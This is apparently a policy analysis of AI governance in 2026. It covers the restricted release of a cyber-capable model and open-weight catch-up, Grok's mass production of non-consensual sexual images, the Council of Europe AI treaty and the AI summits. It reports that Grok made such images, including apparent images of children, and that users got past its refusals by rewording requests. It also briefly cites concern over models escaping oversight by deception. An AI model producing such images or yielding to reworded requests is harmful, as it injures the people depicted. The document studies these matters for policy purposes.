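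Defenders without Mythos could also use weaker public models, and Anthropic sold a security product built on one. But they could not count on keeping access to American models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June order shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, whom the project had just admitted. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry reports that some 46 countries are now funding about 135 projects to build their own AI, which is slow and expensive. A quicker way to avoid dependence on Washington is to download an open-weight model, which no government or company can switch off afterwards, and the most capable of those are Chinese.

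### How soon others caught up

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Its American rival OpenAI was much quicker. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AISI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview produced some of the largest jumps in ability the institute had ever measured, both in April. GPT-5.5 was on public sale by mid-June. So Anthropic's restraint kept its own model from people who might misuse it, but it did not keep similar ability from the public for long.

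GPT-5.5 still ran on OpenAI's computers, where the company could watch for misuse and ban users. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, nor can it recall copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. Defenders therefore have as long to prepare as the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

AISI estimated this lag in July by matching each open-weight model to an older closed model with similar results. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short hacking exercises. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Other estimates are a little longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind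 on cyber* estimates six to seven months, using a different index and a later model. A US government test put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind in overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

All these comparisons were with models older than Mythos, and AISI warned that they did not show whether open-weight developers could repeat April's jump. Moonshot has since done so with its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, reports that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest. Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and seven months after it announced Mythos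 Preview.

Simulations make attacks look easier than they are. The earlier simulated networks had no human defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The lag is also an average over particular tests, which don't measure all the skills real attackers need. Even so, the lag seems to be a matter of months.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the firm of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform to do this at scale and to switch between access routes to avoid detection.

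China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge after Washington threatened investigations and sanctions. It also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a summary and translation from Georgetown University's CSET. These replies are in tension, because the ministry was defending a practice it also denied.

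Kratsios said that the government had information but did not include it in his post. The dates allow some time for copying, but not much, because Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, three in June and fifteen in July. Moonshot could also have built most of K3 beforehand and used Fable only at the end.

The US administration supported open-weight AI in general but accused one Chinese developer of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). American companies were divided over open models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, led a public letter in favour of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with much of the letter but disputed that open weights make security easier, and he warned that China might use more powerful models to gain a lasting military advantage, as Caixin Global (2026) reported.

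Meanwhile the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested K3 together. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one attempt out of ten. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. So K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking so far, but well short of Mythos. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

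The Decoder, a German news site, suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was weak at hacking. This is plausible, because Fable's safeguards would have kept most of its hacking skill out of the outputs Moonshot could collect, but it is still a guess. Within four months, K3.1 Pro made the explanation much less reassuring.

Whether the accusation was true has limited bearing on the question of control. If Moonshot copied Fable, restricting Mythos to a small group was not enough, because a rival could learn from the version on public sale. If Moonshot built K3 without Anthropic's help, no rule about access to American models would have slowed it. In either case, Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, five days after the accusation.

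### Did control without a treaty work?

On one reading, controlling Mythos without a treaty worked. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, and about 50 organisations started work immediately. The US government intervened three days after the June launch and reversed its intervention in under three weeks. States cannot negotiate a treaty nearly that fast. If the most important threat is an open-weight model that nobody can monitor, the partners had up to seven months' warning, and their repairs will keep protecting people outside the partnership.

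This is a strong case for letting developers and governments act without waiting for a treaty, but a weaker one for relying on such action alone. The government's speed also led to an order that cut off defenders along with everyone else, over an ability that, if Anthropic's tests are right, was already on sale to the public. The value of the delay depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired by November, and nobody has published that count.

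The other reading is that the world was lucky in which firm came first. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, though no law required it to, and it chose the partners and when to release a public version. Most states had no part in these decisions. They were left only partly exposed, since they also benefited from the repairs, but the arrangement could not bind the next developer. An American export order applies to Anthropic but not to a Chinese firm that trains its own model and gives it away.

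Restraint by some developers still lowered the risk for a time, but the benefit had an expiry date, and others set it.

A treaty would have changed that only if China had joined and the text had covered open-weight releases. A treaty among only the United States and its allies might usefully have protected foreign defenders from the June cutoff, but Moonshot would have remained outside it. Four days before K3's weights came out, the two institutes reported that its safeguards did not prevent hacking, but they had no authority to ask for a delay. Given how far K3 trailed the leading models, a regulator might reasonably have let the release go ahead. The decision on K3.1 Pro would have been harder, and AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 appeared only after the weights were public.

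## AI-made sexual images and the limits of national law

Mythos tested the argument about danger. A few months earlier, another case had tested the ethical argument that developers owe some protection to people abroad whom their systems may hurt. In December 2025 and January 2026, people on the social media platform X used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images. The people in the photographs had no say, whichever country they lived in.

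### What Grok let users do

Grok runs inside X, which Musk also controls, and has its own app and website. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026*, a user could send a request to Grok's public account or click "Edit image with Grok" on any picture on X. Musk announced the editing feature around 29 December. Users flooded the account with requests to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

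The newspaper counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sample (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million images, that share gives about 3 million. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days.

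Neither number is a count of victims. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or try to establish consent. Its total may therefore include images of people who had agreed and of people who do not exist. But both estimates leave out images that users made in Grok's separate app and never posted.

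CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images appeared to show children. Each picture in the sample represents about 231 on X, so this estimate is based on roughly 101 pictures. Chance alone could make the true number about 20% higher or lower, and mistakes about age could add further error, though even a much lower number would be grave. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every picture met a legal definition.

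Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and, reportedly, minors among the people depicted. The United Nations panel found in July that sexual deepfakes and AI-made images of child abuse were circulating more often, and that women and children suffered most of the harm.

### How companies, regulators and courts responded

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
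|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2026 | xAI | Strengthens its filters against sexualised images of children |
| 9 January | xAI | Limits image generation to paying users |
| From 10 January | Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines | Block Grok; all three restore access by early February |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator | Opens a case against X; no provisional finding by mid-October |
| 14 January | X | Announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothes |
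| 20 January | xAI | Applies stricter limits worldwide, by its own account |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opens a case against X; still undecided in early December |
| 26 March | Amsterdam District Court | Orders xAI to stop undressing people without their consent |
| July | Jess Asato, a British MP whom Grok had depicted | Asks the High Court to order permanent safeguards |
| September | US federal judge | Leaves Minnesota's ban on AI-made nude images in force while xAI challenges it |
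| 2 December | European Union | Its ban on "nudification" systems begins to apply |

xAI made its main changes within about three weeks, the later ones after countries had begun to block Grok, but all of them well before the Dutch court ruled. They worked less well than the companies said. Two days after X announced its block, *The Guardian* reported that it had made videos of real women stripping to bikinis and posted them on X. In early March the companies' lawyers rejected any suggestion that Grok could still produce such images. On 9 March Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, got Grok to make a video of a real man undressing. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a further investigation that had found explicit material on the service.

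xAI has put some of the blame on its users. In July it sued a 67-year-old man in South Carolina, alleging that he had used two accounts to make sexual deepfakes of adults and minors and had reworded his requests when Grok refused them (PCWPlus' *Beperelte egyik felhasználóját az xAI a Grokkal készített deepfake-ek miatt*). Such users are responsible for what they do. But if rewording a request was enough, the safeguard was weak.

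The Dutch case shows how far a national court can reach. Offlimits sued two American companies and an Irish one, and the judge accepted jurisdiction over all three. European data protection law lets people sue where they live, and Dutch procedure allowed the judge to hear the related claims together. The judge doubted that the safeguards worked, and noted that the defendants said Grok could not be used to make child abuse images but also argued that no safeguard could be 100% effective.

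According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order bars X from offering Grok while the breach continues and sets a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. A company in breach would reach that limit after 100 days. Offlimits (2026), which won the case, argues that the order has worldwide effect because it protects people who live in the Netherlands and Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives. This reading is sensible, because xAI has to stop Grok from undressing anyone in photos unless it can tell which people live in the Netherlands.

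Regulators moved more slowly and had narrower powers. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site. But MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* reported that Ofcom's case covers X but not xAI, because Britain's Online Safety Act gives the regulator little power over standalone chatbots. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that it narrowed the case to illegal content in October, after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see pornography.

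The European Commission's case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". She asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The argument for enforcement is strong for Grok on X but weaker for small undressing sites, which are not very large platforms and never had to write such reports.

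### The EU ban on nudification systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) expands the AI Act's list of forbidden practices. The new ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Public anger over Grok helped to bring about the ban, according to Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026).

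A company may not put an AI system on the European market if the system's purpose is to make such material. A second rule, the one that matters for general tools like Grok, bars any system that people can foreseeably and repeatedly get to make such material without significant technical changes, if the company has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. A company can still build a model that is technically able to produce nudity, provided that its safeguards match the current state of the art and it corrects misuse that it observes or learns about.

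The ban does not cover many of the images that made Grok notorious. Its definition of intimate parts includes genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and the regulation expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show none of these. A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini she never wore is therefore usually outside the ban, even if she finds it humiliating, unless it shows sexual activity. She may still have a claim under data protection or privacy law, as in the Dutch case.

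Like the rest of the AI Act, the ban applies to foreign companies that offer their systems in Europe. It also applies to those who use a system to make the forbidden material, but the Act's duties for users do not extend to people acting for purely personal reasons. A teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo therefore falls under national criminal law instead.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, which would include Grok on X. Under the regulation, this supervision starts with the platforms' own risk reports, but X left Grok out of its reports. National authorities oversee most small operators. When the ban took effect, the Commission was asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms, according to Euronews'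 *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

### What treaties already covered

Binding treaties already address the worst sexual images of children. An optional protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, in force since 2002, requires members to criminalize producing or distributing "any representation, by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated explicit sexual activity, or of a child's sexual parts for primarily sexual purposes. That wording is broad enough to cover AI-made images. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including the United States, which never ratified the main convention.

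The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime also covers realistic images of minors in sexually explicit conduct, though members can opt out of that part. The United States accepted that part only as far as its Constitution allows. Neither treaty sets rules for developers. Some of the sexualised pictures of children that CCDH counted, such as those of children in swimwear, may also not meet the treaties' definitions.

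Adults had less protection. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires members to make it a crime to intentionally share an intimate image without the consent of the person in it. But it defines an intimate image as a visual recording, made by any means, that was private at the time of recording. A fake made from a holiday photo fits this definition poorly because nothing private was recorded. A court might read "by any means" generously enough to include the fake, but the article would still cover only sharing an image, not making one or offering the tool. Members may also require proof of intent to cause harm, and a user could exploit that by saying he was joking.

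The convention, including this limited article, was not in force during the Grok episode. About 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. It enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and only a few states had ratified it by early 2026. Its provisions on sharing electronic evidence and extraditing suspects may be more useful, since they would help police pursue an operator in another member state. Human rights groups fear that governments will use the same provisions against critics abroad.

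### What stayed out of reach

The Grok episode gives some support to the view that national law is enough. X and xAI have staff, subscribers and revenue in many countries, so blocking orders and the threat of fines gave them reason to act. The companies changed the product when the first official cases were just beginning. However, the effect of law is hard to separate from that of bad publicity. The limit to paying users, for instance, came before the first country blocked Grok and Ofcom opened its case.

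X's promise in mid-January does suggest that law had an effect. The company said that Grok would stop undressing real people in jurisdictions where this was illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Under that promise, national law protected people only in countries that had such a law. xAI introduced worldwide limits within days, but it did so voluntarily and could reverse them.

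Small operators have much less to lose. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, checked the ten most-visited undressing sites on the morning the ban took effect and could still open nine of them in Germany and Italy. The sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide, so about five visits in six came from outside the EU. Visits don't measure how many images were made, but if one visit in ten produced a single picture, these sites would make 3.8 million a month, more than CCDH estimated Grok made in 11 days.

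Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture, to avoid undressing a real person. None refused the picture because of its content, eight began work without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Because the person did not exist, the test cannot prove that the sites would break the law, though their main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. A check on the first morning also cannot show whether the ban will work. Regulators have had some success with small sites. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* reports that Ofcom had already fined one over its age checks, though not for undressing people.

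A treaty might help with sites like these, and the obstacles are smaller than for frontier AI. A state gives up almost nothing by banning nudification tools, so it has little reason to fear that rivals will gain by allowing them. An agreement would also be useful even if some states stayed out, because closing any one site prevents some harm. The difficulty is enforcement, because a treaty would add little if the state hosting a site joined but did not act against it.

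Another approach needs no new treaty. Mantzarlis found that the sites depend on large companies such as Cloudflare and Google to operate, and found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of them. These companies are subject to American and European law, and pressure on a few of them could disrupt many small sites at once.

Neither route does much about open-weight models. At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Under the EU regulation, a developer that has given its model away is expected to do less to correct it after release, which is reasonable because it cannot recall the copies. Someone who runs such a model at home doesn't visit any of the sites, so they aren't counted in the 38 million. The police are likely to learn of the images only if that person shares them.

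## The Council of Europe treaty on AI

The treaties that bear on Grok's images deal with crime and children's rights in general. One binding treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is about AI itself. It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, but it was not yet in force in late 2026.

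### Who negotiated it

The Council's 46 member states negotiated the treaty with the European Union and eleven other states, including Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States. The treaty's explanatory report lists these participants and counts 68 observers from civil society and industry (Council of Europe, 2024). The eleven outside states had no vote. The United States nevertheless dominated the talks alongside the European Commission, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based on interviews. China, India and Russia did not take part.

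A framework convention sets out broad principles and lets states decide how to carry them out. The Council rarely uses this form. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) traces its use for the AI treaty to a feasibility study from December 2020, according to which detailed rules would be premature and might obstruct innovation, and more states would accept a looser text.

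### What the parties must do

The treaty requires each party to make sure that AI respects the human rights the party already recognises, and it creates no new ones. It calls for "adequate" transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must also ensure that someone is accountable when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

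The duties on remedies are more specific. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to help decide who gets a benefit. If the system could significantly affect people's rights, the state must ensure that the office documents it. A rejected applicant must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and must be able to complain to an authority. But a state owes these remedies only where its existing international obligations require them, and in a way that fits its own legal system. The state must also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

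Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce harm from AI, in proportion to how likely and severe the harm is. Where appropriate, the measures must require testing before a system's first use and after any major change. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but it need not do either.

Most of these are duties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state may decide that its existing laws are enough. On the scales Abbott and colleagues proposed, the treaty would rate high on obligation but low on precision and delegation.

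The treaty delegates little authority over follow-up. It has no court of its own and no sanctions. Its members will meet as a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the text but cannot bind anyone. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each party must also give one or more independent domestic bodies the power and resources to oversee compliance, although the explanatory report allows these bodies to sit inside government departments. Parties that disagree must negotiate or use another peaceful method to settle the dispute. Any party can leave on three to four months' notice.

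Stoyanova points out that the European Court of Human Rights often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. The court could use the AI treaty in the same way, so the treaty could indirectly influence judgments that bind states.

### What Article 3 covers and leaves out

Article 3 determines which AI activities these duties apply to.

Parties must apply the whole treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The treaty therefore covers a company that runs a welfare algorithm under contract for a city.

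Each party must also "address risks and impacts" from all other private activity, but it chooses how. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and it can change that choice at any time.

The second option is very loose. The Council of Europe's explanatory report accepts voluntary measures, so a government might try to satisfy the treaty by encouraging companies to make pledges. Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, objected in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that neither the treaty nor the report explains what would be enough to comply. Stoyanova thinks even the difference between the two options is hard to define.

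The treaty requires governments to do something about the risks of private AI, so some summaries go too far in saying that it exempts private companies. But a government that did very little might still comply.

**National security.** A party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests. Critics call this a blanket exemption. Such activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, but those obligations bind states anyway. The treaty does cover ordinary police work, and it covers dual-use systems when their purpose is something other than national security. However, no body under the treaty can overrule a government that claims the exemption too broadly.

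The treaty does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would probably cover testing a hiring program on real applicants, but not measuring a model's hacking skill on an isolated network. A party to the treaty could still argue that a model able to break out of the network puts people's rights at risk.

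This exclusion leaves much of AI development outside the treaty. The explanatory report lists eight stages in the life of an AI system, and the first four (design, data collection, model building and testing) normally happen before anyone outside the developer can use the system. For a frontier model, these stages include the training run and most of the tests for dangerous abilities.

There are two qualifications. First, a system that emerges from research must "in principle" comply once it is available, and the report also applies this to the system's design and development. So a developer could not defend a discriminatory model by saying that it chose the training data before release. Second, parties should exchange information about risks that arise in research, where they consider this appropriate.

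But rules that begin at release come too late to prevent harm in the laboratory, such as the theft of a dangerous model before its developer has announced it. They may never apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use, because the treaty does not define "made available". Even if the United States had ratified the treaty and applied its principles to companies, those principles would hardly have affected Claude Mythos Preview before April 2026, when Anthropic gave it to its partners.

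The treaty excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps the organisation out of defence. Babická and Giacomin object that the Council's human rights law still applies in wartime, and that military technology is often put to civilian use later. The treaty would cover a system developed for the military once it moved into civilian use, but would not cover its military development.

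### Norway, Ukraine and the EU on private firms

By October 2026, three signatories had declared how they would deal with private companies.

| Signatory | Date of declaration | Approach to private firms | Ratified by 23 October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply the treaty's principles and obligations | No |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take "other appropriate measures" | No |
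| European Union | 15 May 2026 | Apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act | Yes |

Norway's declaration is a single sentence that names no law. Ukraine's does not describe its measures, so nobody could use it to check whether Ukraine was keeping its promise. The omission may be understandable, since Ukraine is at war and has yet to settle its AI legislation, but it also shows how little the treaty requires a declaration to include.

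The EU's declaration is the most concrete. According to the Treaty Database, which the Dutch government maintains, it covers private actors that place AI systems on the European market, make them available or use them there, but it does not mention developing them. Companies have to obey the AI Act with or without the treaty, so ratification changes little for them. Ratification might make the Act slightly harder to repeal, since the EU would then need another way to meet its treaty obligations, but the EU could amend its declaration.

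The other 18 signatories had made no declaration about companies. They are not late, because they can still do so when they ratify.

### Status in late 2026

On 23 October 2026, the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories and one ratification. Fifteen signatories are members of the Council of Europe, and the others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026).

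Only the EU has ratified the treaty. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council, must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member, so four more are needed, including at least three from members. No further ratification had come to light by early December. The treaty also has a waiting period of just over three months, so even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

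Some web pages wrongly report that the treaty has already entered into force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives the date as 1 November 2025 and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified the treaty. The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed it, and France is not listed separately in the database because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 members.

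The delay also keeps other countries out. Until the treaty enters into force, only the Council's members, the EU and the states that helped negotiate it can join, although Hoxtell describes it as universally open. After that, the Council can invite other countries if every existing party agrees. Hoxtell lists Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea among the countries that have shown interest in the Council's AI work, but they will have to wait. Even if China wanted to join, it would need the consent of every party.

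### How the exemptions came about

The first drafts were much stronger. They covered AI activities by public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision. Stoyanova found that a new draft in July 2023 removed the direct coverage of private firms and most of these rights. That draft kept the right to know that one is dealing with a machine, but the final text replaced it with a duty on states to "seek to ensure" that people are told.

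By January 2024, the dispute over companies had stalled the talks. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin. They wanted an "opt-in", under which the treaty would apply to a country's companies only if its government chose to include them. The EU wanted an "opt-out", under which the treaty would apply to companies unless their government exempted them. The final text is close to an opt-in, but the European Commission won a requirement that each party declare its choice.

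The American position partly reflected domestic law. Hoxtell explains that Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and that President Biden's executive order mostly concerned federal agencies. The American negotiators did not want to promise rules for companies when their government might have no power to make them.

The sides were reversed on national security. Hoxtell's interviewees said the United States wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without changing how their security services use AI. But EU member states had insisted on a national security exemption in the EU's AI Act, and they did not authorize the Commission to accept a treaty without one.

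| Limit in Article 3 | Who wanted it | Who resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of how to treat private firms | United States, Canada, Israel, Japan, Britain | European Commission, civil society groups |
| National security | EU member states and some others | United States, civil society groups |
| Research before release | Most governments | Civil society groups |
| National defence | European Commission, in line with the Council's statute | Civil society groups, human rights bodies |

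This account is hard to check because the Council keeps states' negotiating positions confidential, as it usually does, and refused Stoyanova's request to see them. The dispute over companies is the best-documented part, because the press reported it at the time. The evidence for the American position on national security comes mainly from the interviews.

### The critics

Most of the criticism concerned the treaty's coverage of companies. ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* called for equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemption for national security. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reported that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, called the text a "missed opportunity". The Council's Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the treaty but regretted that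 it did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

These critics are right that a treaty on AI and human rights has a large gap if it is vague about the companies that build most of the systems. For example, if the United States ratified the treaty and chose "other appropriate measures", it could argue that xAI's own promises to limit its chatbot, Grok, were part of those measures.

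It is less clear that companies themselves weakened the text. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, suspected that lobbying spending by large technology firms was partly responsible. Hoxtell found that company representatives said little in the talks because they realised early that the treaty would hardly affect them. Companies may still have lobbied governments privately, but the limits of American law and the EU's wish for a large membership explain most of the outcome.

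Civil society groups also complained about the process, because the states excluded them from the drafting group and gave them little time to comment on new texts. Governments replied that they needed to speak frankly and that earlier positions had leaked. The groups did win some changes, including the duty to assess risks to human rights and the wording that ties national security activities to international law.

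### Did the trade pay off?

Defenders of the compromise argued that a stricter treaty would have lost the countries that mattered most. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* said during the final talks in March 2024 that the treaty would have less power and reach without the United States, Canada and Japan. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members also preferred a large membership to an ambitious text. They gave up little by doing so, because the AI Act would regulate companies in Europe anyway.

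The argument can justify only one of the four limits, the flexibility on private firms, which the United States demanded. The United States argued against the national security exemption. Nearly all governments wanted to leave research out, because they feared slowing innovation and thought that the risks to rights arose when people used AI. That view is reasonable for a welfare algorithm, but not for a model that could be stolen or cause harm before release. A treaty without the United States would probably have left research out too.

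The concession on private firms secured the signatures of all five governments that had threatened to stay out of the treaty, but none of them had ratified it by 23 October 2026. Hoxtell thought it "highly unlikely" that the United States would ratify it under President Trump. Signing alone does not bind the United States to the treaty's terms.

This matters because so much AI development is American. If neither the United States nor China joins, the treaty's parties will be home to the developers of at most about one in eight of the notable models the UN panel counted for 2025.

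The concession also weakened the treaty only slightly. Under the opt-out that the EU wanted, the United States could still have exempted its companies, though it would have had to do so openly. The loss is greater compared with the drafts of 2022 and early 2023, but nothing suggests that the five governments would have accepted those drafts.

The compromise had not secured American ratification by late 2026, though a later American government could still ratify without renegotiating the text. The treaty also lets its members add agreements on specific subjects, which could bind only the states that want stricter rules. Amending the treaty itself would be harder, because every party has to accept an amendment before it takes effect.

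In the meantime, the Council has developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights. Any government can use it, whether or not it has signed the treaty. According to Hoxtell, a training session in June 2025 drew 100 participants from 30 countries. Attendance doesn't show that any of them changed how they use AI, but the treaty can't yet require even that much.

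Governments have a selfish reason to ratify soon, because only parties will have a say in the conference's rules. The parties must agree on these rules within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and the rules will determine how much states have to reveal in their reports. If the United States stays out, other countries will decide how closely the conference examines its members, and any later American government that joins will have to start from their rules.

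## The AI summits and the safety promises companies made

While the Council of Europe's treaty awaits ratifications, governments have discussed the safety of frontier AI mostly at a series of summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The summits are the main non-binding coalition on AI, but they have no charter or fixed membership, and a government takes part by endorsing the text the host has negotiated. Companies have also made promises at the summits, some more specific than anything the governments signed.

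### Four declarations

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the first summit text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. In it, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models. The declaration contains very little that a country could break. The governments resolved to study the risks together and to build "respective risk-based policies", which left each of them free to choose its own. They encouraged developers to be open about their safety plans, but no government promised to require it.

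The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main texts, both reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. China signed neither. The ministers were more specific about danger than the governments at any other summit, describing models that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They planned to work with companies on thresholds for such risks and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

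The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds. Its signatories called for AI to be safe and praised the first two summits, but they promised nothing new about frontier models. The French hosts wanted to talk about investment, jobs and access to AI, and they invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, while Britain had capped its summit at about 100 people. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents (CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*), though that slightly overstates the change.

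The New Delhi Declaration, from India's summit in February 2026, no longer even uses the word "safety" (full text in Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Its section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The rest is about access to computing, skills, science, energy use and economic growth. Most of the concrete items are platforms and guidance notes that the governments only "take note of", and nearly all of these are labelled voluntary. Companies also made some voluntary commitments in Delhi, but Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes promises centred on data about how people use AI.

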